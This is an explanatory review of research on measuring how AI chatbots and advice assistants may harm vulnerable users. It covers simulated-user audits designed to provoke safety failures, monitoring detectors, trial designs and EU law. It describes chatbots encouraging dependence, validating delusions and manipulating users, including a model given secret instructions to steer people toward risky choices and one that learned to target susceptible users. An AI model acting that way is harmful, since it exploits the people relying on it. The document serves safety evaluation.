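Researchers can't ethically give a suicidal teenager a chatbot that they suspect might make her worse, so trials tend to leave out children and people in crisis, who may be among those most at risk. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of treatments for depression and anxiety, excluded children under 14, people at risk of suicide, and people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. Yet 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*.

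*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) found only 11 studies of chatbots and suicide risk, several of which used invented cases instead of patients. One of the 11 was a pilot randomized trial. A chatbot built for emergency departments also improved the care of suicidal patients there, so people in crisis can sometimes take part in research if the assistant is designed to help them and clinicians are nearby.

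Even where trials exist, they may not record harm. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, mostly of adults, and found that few tracked adverse events systematically. The heaviest users are also usually missing from trials, because most trials are short and many set how much participants use the assistant.

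Researchers have several substitutes for an ordinary trial:

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Invented user profiles and a real chatbot | Conversations, with ratings of the chatbot's replies | Whether a real person would end up worse off |
| Conversation monitoring | A chatbot's replies to real users | How often it behaves in ways that might be risky | Whether that behaviour hurt anyone |
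| Natural experiment | Outcomes before and after a change that affected only some people | An estimate of the change's effect | Whether something else happened to one group at the same time |
| Staged rollout | Outcomes of users who got a new version earlier or later, at random | The new version's effect compared with the old one's | Effects that appear only after everyone has the new version |
| Safer-version trial | Outcomes of users randomly given the current version or a safer one | How much better people do with the safer one | Whether they would do better still with no assistant |

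### Simulated users with psychiatric problems

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a language model play people with mental health problems and try to draw nine chatbots into harmful replies. Three psychiatrists developed 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities with six things a user might want:

- **Vulnerabilities:** depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment.
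- **Wants:** agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky plan, reassurance that makes it easier to avoid a problem, a close bond with the chatbot, agreement that symptoms are trivial, and admiration for an extreme mental state.

One simulated user, for example, was manic and wanted permission for a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user. It was told to stay in character and provoke a safety failure, but not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each of the 30 profiles talked to each of the nine chatbots three times, for up to ten exchanges, giving 810 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

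Ratings were highest for users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. They were lower when a mentally healthy simulated user wanted the same six things, so the vulnerability mattered as well as the request. Ratings also tended to rise as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would miss. The researchers think this happens when ordinary support reinforces a particular illness. For example, reassurance is normally kind, but giving it to someone with OCD twenty times a day can keep the compulsion going.

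Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average rating (1.0), followed by GPT-5 (3.0), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models have since replaced all nine chatbots. Claude models played both the user and the judge, which may have biased the ratings. However, GPT-5.2 rated the same conversations much as Claude had, with a correlation of 0.91. When GPT-5 played both roles in a new audit of Sonnet 4.5, the average rose to 1.9, which is still low. The researchers did not repeat the other chatbots' audits this way.

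The title calls the method "clinically validated", which could easily mislead. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges, and their ratings agreed moderately with the automated ones (a correlation of 0.49), slightly better than they agreed with one another (0.41). The doctors also judged about 80% of the exchanges broadly plausible or better. These results support the automated ratings of what chatbots wrote. But no patient took part, so nobody knows whether a reply rated 8 leaves people worse off than a reply rated 3. The ratings also don't show how often chatbots behave badly in ordinary use, because the simulated users were designed to make them fail.

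### Changing one message

In a simulation, researchers can return to the same point in a conversation, change one message, and compare how the conversation continues with and without the change, which is impossible with a person. Weilnhammer and colleagues did this with about 500 of their conversations, starting from the chatbot's first reply rated 7 or more.

In one experiment, researchers took chatbot replies that had been rated highly concerning, replaced the user's message just before each reply with a calmer version, and had the chatbot answer it. They also had the chatbot answer the original message again, because they had picked replies with high ratings and a new reply would probably score lower by chance alone. The chatbots' answers to the calmer messages were much less concerning than their new answers to the originals.

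In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies were only about 0.4 points less concerning on the ten-point scale than those in the unchanged conversation. The benefit may have been small because the simulated user still had instructions to provoke a failure. A real person might calm down after one good reply, or leave and look for a chatbot that agrees with them.

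### Criteria from experts in many fields

Psychiatrists can judge a reply to someone in a manic episode, but teachers or lawyers may be better judges of advice about homework or a tenancy. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, invited experts from different fields to propose what chatbots should be tested on. Each expert submits:

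- evidence that a behaviour matters to people's lives;
- a description of the user, including what the chatbot knows about them and what it doesn't;
- a rule for deciding whether the behaviour is present, with examples.

The researchers combined these proposals with criteria from existing benchmarks, including one on risks to children. A language model drafted each criterion, and the project's experts revised the drafts. The October 2026 version has 809 criteria, 460 for desirable behaviour and 349 for harmful behaviour.

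For each criterion, a language model wrote three situations and adapted each one for a teenager and an adult. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the teenagers and adults in conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Across 48,540 conversations, the models passed 68.7% of the tests for showing a desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding a harmful one. They supported independent reasoning less often with simulated teenagers than with simulated adults, and encouraged dependence more often.

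The result for teenagers is a reason to look more closely at a group that trials often exclude. But the researchers changed the user's circumstances and tactics along with the age, so the difference may not be due to age alone. The project's experts also thought that the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they checked, so the 53.1% probably understates how often these models avoid harmful behaviour in ordinary use.

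In a separate review, most experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. This shows that they could usually recognise a behaviour, but not that the behaviour harms people. In one example, a learner asks a chatbot to choose between a design course and a programming course, and the test is whether the chatbot invites her to weigh the options herself. Inviting her to do so seems like good teaching, but a learner with an hour left to enrol might be better off with a direct answer.

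### Monitoring real conversations

Simulations cover only the kinds of users that researchers think of, while monitoring covers whoever uses the system, including people in crisis and people who chat for hours every night. But chat logs rarely show what happened to these people afterwards. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (November 2026), therefore looked for AI behaviours that might contribute to harm. For example, an affectionate reply might be harmless to most people but, repeated for months, deepen one lonely person's dependence, and nobody could tell from the reply alone which effect it would have.

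The researchers built detectors for eight behaviours. Four are claims a chatbot might make about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. The other four are:

- asking the user to stay or return for the chatbot's own sake;
- presenting itself as better than human relationships or a substitute for them;
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens;
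- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy.

In the best detector, a simple statistical model screens every reply and sends suspicious ones to a language model for a final decision. The researchers tested it on replies that a person had labelled. On average across the eight behaviours, 86% of its flags were correct (precision) and it caught 76% of the real cases (recall).

Precision could be much lower in ordinary conversations, where these behaviours are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 replies encourage attachment, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 8 harmless ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, even though it flags fewer than one in a thousand harmless replies.

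The detector flagged 1.5% of replies in a sample of ordinary conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 14.9% in a collection of conversations that showed signs of delusion. People with delusions may steer a chatbot towards talking about its consciousness, and the two sets of conversations differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the behaviours cause delusions.

After a chatbot reply was flagged for encouraging attachment, the next reply was about seven times as likely as an average reply to be flagged for the same thing. Akpinar and colleagues see this as a reason to track whole conversations, which seems right. But one risky reply may not have led to the next, since some users may have asked for romance throughout.

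To protect privacy, the detector reads only the chatbot's replies, so on its own it can't show whether vulnerable users get risky replies more often. It also doesn't look for bad advice in general, so it would probably miss a chatbot that recommended the worse investment fund, or one that had learned to encourage only gullible users to take drugs, as in the simulated training described earlier.

### Whether replies predict effects on people

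Audits and monitoring measure what a chatbot writes, which can be a poor guide to its effects. The Google DeepMind study showed that a model that manipulates more often isn't always more influential. The kind of manipulation may matter too. In an exploratory analysis, Akbulut and colleagues found that attacks on an out-group were associated with more belief change, unlike the appeals to guilt or fear mentioned earlier. Adding up all the flags in a conversation could therefore combine behaviours with opposite effects.

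The same model also used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with people. When it was instructed to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained a manipulative cue, about twice the share with people. When it had only a covert goal, the share was 22.3%, about two and a half times the share with people. Harsher instructions may explain some of this gap. The researchers could use them with simulated users because no real person would read the replies.

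Asking a model what it would do, without any conversation, can be even more misleading. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested much smaller donations to participants than it chose when the researchers asked it directly. Its average suggestion was within £1 of the human advisers', and Maier and colleagues think this is because it adapted to what each person wanted. A simulated user would reproduce this result only if it expressed the same wishes as a real person.

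Simulated users often don't behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too alike, which made AI agents look more successful than they were. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulators overestimated success with real people on moderately hard tasks but underestimated it on the hardest.

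Results are better when simulators have detailed profiles. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between such simulators' ratings of assistants and people's ratings, for maths tutoring and document writing. None of these three studies tested people in a mental health crisis, for whom simulations are most needed and hardest to check.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared mental health tests with real use. A purpose-built mental health chatbot produced harmful content in 0.4% to 11.3% of cases on tests about suicide and self-harm. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found no case of suicide risk in which it had failed to offer crisis resources, but found three mentions of self-harm that it had not responded to properly. The test results may have been worse because the tests concentrate on difficult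 cases. However, most of the researchers work for the company that makes the chatbot, and offering someone a crisis line doesn't show that they were safe afterwards.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes a company or government changes who can use a chatbot, and researchers can compare people on either side of the change. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). Researchers could compare its 17-year-old users with its 18-year-old users, before and after the ban. Here is an invented example:

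| Users | Slept badly before the ban | Slept badly after it |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 17 | 30% | 27% |
| Aged 18 | 31% | 30% |

The share with bad sleep fell by 3 percentage points among the 17-year-olds, who were banned, and by 1 point among the 18-year-olds, who kept their access. If both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the ban reduced that share by 2 points. That assumption could fail if, for example, more of the 18-year-olds had just left school.

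This comparison has other problems. Teenagers could lie about their age or switch to another chatbot, which would make the ban's effect look smaller. Character.AI also limited daily chat time before the ban, so the baseline has to predate those limits. Losing a chatbot could also hurt someone who depends on it. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports a bioethics professor's warning that the ban might put some young users at risk of self-harm. If 17-year-olds did worse after the ban, the chatbot might have been good for them, or it might have made them dependent. The comparison also provides little evidence about 13-year-olds.

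New laws could provide more comparisons. US states passed 16 chatbot laws in 2026, and if similar laws take effect at different times, researchers can compare states where a law is in effect with states where it isn't yet. But statewide figures would dilute the effect. If a law changed chatbot use for 5% of teenagers and cut self-harm among them by 2 percentage points, the rate for all teenagers would fall by only 0.1 points.

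### Staged rollouts and safer versions

Companies can create a fairer comparison by randomizing who gets an update first and using those still waiting as the comparison group. If a company would otherwise have released the update to everyone at once, the staged rollout exposes nobody to added risk. Researchers can also include the heaviest users, identified by their usage before the update. The main limitation is that the comparison ends when everyone has the new version, so a two-week rollout would miss dependence that takes six months to develop.

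A trial can run for longer if it randomly gives users either the current assistant or a version that researchers have good reason to think is safer, because nobody gets anything worse than they were already using. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest one such version, in which a second model spots risky replies and rewrites them before the user sees them.

Researchers still need to check that the new version is safer. A version that refuses to discuss suicide might produce fewer alarming replies but leave a frightened person with nobody to talk to. A warmer version might reduce immediate danger but increase dependence.

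This kind of trial also can't show whether either version is harmful in the sense used here, because nobody in it goes without an assistant. Heavy users might do better with the safer version than with the other one, but better still with no assistant at all.

Serious harm is also rare, so these trials have to be very large. If 0.5% of heavy users harm themselves in a given month with the current version and 0.4% with the safer one, researchers need about 140,000 heavy users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few universities could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, if it could reliably find out what happened to them, with their consent.

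Researchers could also use a safer-version trial to test the simulations. Before the trial starts, they could run simulated audits of both versions and predict which groups of users will benefit most from the safer one. If the predictions hold for people with ordinary low mood or mild anxiety, researchers will have more reason to trust simulated audits for people in a psychotic or suicidal crisis, although people in crisis may respond differently.

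## Stopping a trial, restricting an assistant or changing it

Researchers usually check a trial's results at planned points before it ends, so that they can stop early if the assistant is hurting people. Each extra check increases the chance of a false alarm, so they use a stopping test, which requires stronger evidence than a single test at the end would. Most stopping tests use only the average over everyone in the trial.

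### How an average can keep a harmful trial running

*Should I Stop or Should I Go* (Adam, Yin and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials of 2,000 people with one check halfway through. The treatment made outcomes worse for 10% of people and had no effect on the rest. Even when outcomes for those 10% worsened by one standard deviation, the O'Brien–Fleming test, a common stopping test, halted fewer than 20% of the trials.

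After 1,000 people, the average harm in such a trial is 0.1 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.063. That is 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.37 needed to stop the trial. Among the 100 or so people in the harmed group, the estimated harm would be about 1 standard deviation, with a standard error of 0.2, so a test on that group alone would almost always stop the trial.

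The problem is worse when other people benefit. In the money example, 800 people gain 4 points and 200 lose 6, so the average effect is +2. A test for average harm would almost never stop that trial, however many people took part.

### Searching for the harmed group at each check

Adam and colleagues developed a method called CLASH (Causal Latent Analysis for Stopping Heterogeneously) for trials in which nobody knows beforehand who might be harmed. At each check, the researchers follow four steps:

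1. Divide the participants so far into several parts, such as five. For each part, train a causal forest or a similar method on the other four.
2. Use it to estimate the treatment's effect on each person in the part left out, with a standard error.
3. Turn each estimate into a weight between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that the treatment harms people like her.
4. Run an ordinary stopping test in which each person counts in proportion to her weight.

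If higher scores mean worse outcomes, the weight for person $i$ is

$$\hat w_i = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\delta - \hat\tau_i}{\hat\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $\hat\tau_i$ is her estimated effect, $\hat\sigma_i$ is its standard error, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\delta$ is the smallest harm the researchers care about. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.2. An estimated harm of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.98, and an estimate of zero gives 0.31. As the trial grows and the standard error falls to 0.05, the weight for an estimate of zero drops to 0.02, so people whom the treatment doesn't affect gradually stop diluting the test.

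The first two steps are a form of the cross-fitting described earlier. Here, it prevents a bad outcome that happened by chance from increasing that person's own weight.

In simulated trials of 4,000 people, when the treatment harmed one in eight, CLASH stopped the trial much more often than the same tests applied to the average effect. When the harm was large, it did as well as a test run only on the harmed group. When the treatment harmed nobody, CLASH raised no more false alarms than the tests on the average effect.

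CLASH still had a clear advantage with 1,000 people, about the size of many trials of AI advice, but with 200 people it rarely stopped a harmful trial. It also performed poorly when the researchers supplied 500 characteristics. For outcomes such as the time until a patient recovers, no method that Adam and colleagues tried could detect harm to a group smaller than a quarter of the participants.

### A software update and its false alarms

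Adam and colleagues also applied CLASH to a technology company's 2022 experiment, in which about half of 500,000 users received a software update. The experiment measured how bad the user experience was, and the update made it much worse in one of eight regions. If the results had been checked after every 20,000 users, CLASH would have stopped the experiment at 40,000 users, while a test of the average effect would have stopped it at 60,000.

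That comparison slightly overstates CLASH's advantage. When the researchers shuffled the order of the users 1,000 times, CLASH stopped after 57,200 people on average and the ordinary test after 64,420. CLASH therefore stopped about 7,000 people sooner, and half of those people would have received the update.

The early results were also a poor guide to which regions the update harmed. Positive numbers here mean a worse experience, and every early estimate in the table was statistically significant:

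| Region | Estimate after 40,000 people | Estimate after 500,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.45 | +0.39 |
| 2 | +0.38 | +0.07 |
| 4 | −0.15 | +0.06 |
| 6 | +0.26 | +0.01 (not detectable) |
| 8 | −1.29 | −0.31 |

A company that looked at each region separately would have raised a false alarm in Region 6 and concluded that the update was helping users in Region 4, when it was slightly harming them. CLASH's weights flagged Regions 1 and 2. The update did harm users in both, but the harm in Region 2 was only about a sixth as large as it first appeared.

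These changes are too big for the published standard errors to explain. In Region 6, the estimate moved by more than four standard errors. Perhaps the first users differed from later ones, or the standard errors were too small. CLASH's protection against false alarms assumes that neither is true, and its mathematical guarantee holds only for large samples. In a trial of an assistant, early users could easily differ from later ones too, since the keenest may sign up first.

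### Stopping for everyone or for one group

Adam and colleagues leave the final decision to the researchers running the trial. If a treatment may be killing people in one group, the researchers might stop the trial for everyone. If an update makes an app slow to open on some devices, they might stop the trial only for those users. And if a cancer cure gives some patients headaches, they might continue.

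Stopping a trial for one group skews the final average, because that group then makes up too little of the data. In the software experiment, stopping only in Region 1 would have lowered the estimate of the update's average harm from 0.11 to 0.03. Giving Region 1's data more weight, to match its share of users, brought the estimate back to 0.10.

A stopping rule can't protect participants if the harm appears after they have finished using the assistant. In the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, each person had a single chat, so stopping the trial because of follow-up results could have protected only people who hadn't yet joined. Early stopping is more useful in trials that last for weeks and measure outcomes along the way.

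### Withholding the assistant from a group

Once a trial is over, the obvious response to a harmed group is to stop offering it the assistant. This works only if the company can tell who belongs to the group. Suppose it asks the 1,000 users of the money assistant a screening question and turns away anyone who seems to be behind on a loan:

| Screening question | Turned away, of the 200 who are behind | Turned away, of the 800 others | Total points gained |
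|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Good | 160 | 80 | 2,640 |
| Poor | 100 | 200 | 1,800 |

Screening with the poor question is worse than not screening, because it denies help to 200 people who would have gained 4 points each and protects only 100. Screening may also become less accurate over time, as people learn that they lose access if they answer honestly.

Even if a question identified everyone behind on a loan, excluding them all would exclude some who would benefit. The group's average loss of 6 points could come from 150 people who each lose 10 and 50 who each gain 6. Weak past performance was a similarly imperfect marker in the Kenyan trial. A company also should not simply exclude the people who are worst off, because those at greatest risk of a bad outcome may not be those whom the treatment affects most, as in the student-aid trial.

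The company also needs to consider what people it turns away will do instead. They may see a debt adviser, but they may just as easily open another chatbot that gives worse advice.

### Changing how the assistant gives advice

A company can instead keep the assistant available to everyone and make it less pushy. The assistant could say "one option is" instead of "you need to", give recommendations only on request, or ask users to choose between several options, including doing nothing.

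The earlier comparison of causes suggests that these changes work better against harm from reactance than against harm from wrong advice. They may also not help people who choose badly, since the Kenyan owners could already choose among several suggestions or ignore them all.

A change that helps one group can also leave another worse off. The experiment with selective financial advice suggested this, since self-rated experts accepted more advice and everyone else, if anything, accepted less. The new version therefore needs its own test in each group that might be vulnerable. The best design randomly assigns people to the current version, the new version or a comparison condition, which shows both whether the new version is an improvement and whether it still harms anyone.

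By the earlier formula, researchers need 392 members of the group in each of the three conditions, or 1,176 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two conditions.

### Warning people about manipulation

Warnings are meant to make users more careful without changing the assistant. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans seek advice from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the model's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative and began labelling replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. They could click on a reply to see which words were manipulative and what those words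 might be meant to achieve.

Adding a few warning labels greatly reduced how far the model shifted people's beliefs. The average shift towards the model's goal was 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without the labels and 3.3 points with them. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

But the labels drew on better information than any real product would have. The model had to choose its tactic and hidden goal before writing each reply, and the interface took the labels from this plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model look for manipulation in the text alone, it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other.

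All the advice in this experiment also came from a model with a harmful goal, so people benefited from becoming more suspicious. A real warning system would sometimes flag good advice, which can do harm. In the earlier experiment, warnings of political bias made people less likely to give up a false belief about economics.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* doesn't show who remains unprotected. Smith and colleagues found no sign that the protection varied by topic, but they didn't report whether it varied by type of person. They had asked about age, education and trust in AI beforehand, so they could check. But the published standard deviations imply that, for a group making up a fifth of the sample, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in protection only if the difference was at least about 15 points. That is more than the average benefit, so the trial could easily have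 missed a group whom the warnings didn't help at all.

One hint is that, among people who saw the warnings, those who more often went along with the model without objecting also moved further towards its goal (a correlation of 0.28). A company can't use this behaviour to choose whom to protect in advance, because it appears only during the conversation. People who found the model convincing would also have had less reason to object.

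Warnings can work less well in everyday use. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension with 45 frequent users of ChatGPT or Claude. The extension used a second AI model to check each reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. It only recorded its findings in the first week, then displayed them below the replies in the second. It flagged about 44% of replies in each week.

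Nearly everyone (44 of 45) said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. They challenged the chatbot, checked a fact or asked for a source after 8.7% of flagged replies when they couldn't see the flags and 10.8% when they could. The difference was not statistically significant. People also reported seeking other viewpoints less often in the second week.

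A few participants treated the message "No issues detected" as a sign that an answer was right, and one wrote that it "makes me trust the information more". A tool like this could therefore make people less careful about the bad advice it fails to catch.

Elangovan and colleagues had no control group, so other differences between the two weeks could explain these changes. They also reported no results for vulnerable subgroups, and a sample of 45 people would be too small to produce useful ones. Most participants thought the tool would help people in emotional distress, but that was only their opinion. Participants rated 80% of the warnings about relying on a chatbot for health or legal matters as helpful, compared with 42% of those about human-like language. Some who wanted a supportive chat objected to warnings about warmth or flattery. If lonely users feel the same way, they may ignore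 the warnings they most need.

### Weighing one group's gain against another's loss

Sometimes no available change removes the harm without also reducing the benefit. Suppose the company can't identify people behind on a loan well enough to turn them away, and has three versions of the money assistant to choose from:

| Version | Effect on each of 800 users | Effect on each of 200 users behind on a loan | Summed benefit | Sum with losses counted three times |
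|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | +4 | −6 | 2,000 | −400 |
| Advice only on request | +2 | −1 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| General information only | +1 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

A company that gives equal weight to points gained and lost will keep the current version. If it counts each point lost as heavily as three points gained, it will give advice only on request. If it requires that no group end up worse off on average, it can offer only general information.

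The best option depends on the weight given to a point lost. With these numbers, the current version is best if a point lost counts for less than 1.6 points gained, advice on request is best if it counts for between 1.6 and 4, and general information is best if it counts for more than 4.

Summing has the advantage of treating everyone's points equally, but a point may matter more to some people than to others. Six points could decide whether someone already behind on rent is evicted, while four points might slightly increase someone else's savings. Giving extra weight to losses allows for this, and for the view that causing a loss is worse than failing to provide a gain. No weight is obviously correct, though, and a company could pick the one that favours its product.

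A floor is simple and hard to evade, but it can be extreme. If 990 people each gain 10 points and a group of 10 each lose half a point, a strict floor blocks the assistant. The result also depends on how the company draws the groups. If it combined the 200 people behind on a loan with 400 of the others, that group would gain about 0.7 points on average from the current version, and the version would pass. The company should therefore define the groups before it sees the results.

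A mixed rule seems better than any of the three alone. A company could set a floor for serious and lasting harms, such as eviction or self-harm, and give extra weight to smaller losses. It should also say in advance whether the floor applies to a group's estimated effect or, as with a non-inferiority margin, to the worst value in the confidence interval.

### Data that can protect people or exploit them

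An assistant may need to know which users are in debt in order to protect them. The same information would help a lender find people desperate enough to accept a bad loan. The law firm Holla gives the example of offering older people more expensive insurance because of their reduced cognitive abilities. An assistant that knew about those abilities could instead explain the policy more slowly and suggest that the person talk to a relative first.

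The statistical methods also work for either purpose. A causal forest trained on people's financial security can find those whom an assistant harms, and one trained on their spending can find those whom it most easily persuades to buy. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned in training to single out susceptible users without anyone asking it to, so telling staff not to misuse a profile isn't enough.

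Not collecting the data is also risky, because researchers can't detect harm to a group they never measured. A reasonable compromise is to collect sensitive answers for a trial with people's consent, keep them separate from the product and its advertising, and delete them afterwards. If the trial finds harm, the company can often change the assistant for everyone without profiling any user.

Protective tools can expose people's data too. The Safety Nudges extension sent conversations to a second AI company for checking. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that a model running on the user's device could reduce this exposure, but they didn't test one.

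### What European law prohibits

*Article 5* of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, as described earlier. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

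The Bundesnetzagentur gives two examples of exploiting vulnerabilities: an AI toy that encourages children to complete dangerous challenges, and a system that targets older people with scams. Breaking either ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Pingen (2025). Lawful advertising and other legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, according to Recital 29 of the Act.

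The law covers systems that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a company can break it without meaning to. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that learned from user ratings to encourage gullible people to take drugs. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited their vulnerability and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely.

Much of the harm subgroup tests can find probably falls outside both bans. The Kenyan assistant, for example, gave weaker businesses ordinary advice, and nothing suggests it exploited their situation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the bans as protecting people's ability to make their own decisions. An assistant can give advice that harms one group without impairing that ability.

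The requirement of significant harm also excludes small losses, even though, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. A regulator can't tell from an average loss of 0.2 standard deviations whether anyone suffered significant harm. Researchers who want their results to help enforce the law should also count severe outcomes, such as evictions or hospital admissions, in each group.

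Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess and reduce several large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, because developers can observe this before release. The code focuses mainly on manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so a developer could follow it and still overlook an assistant that harms a few people in debt.
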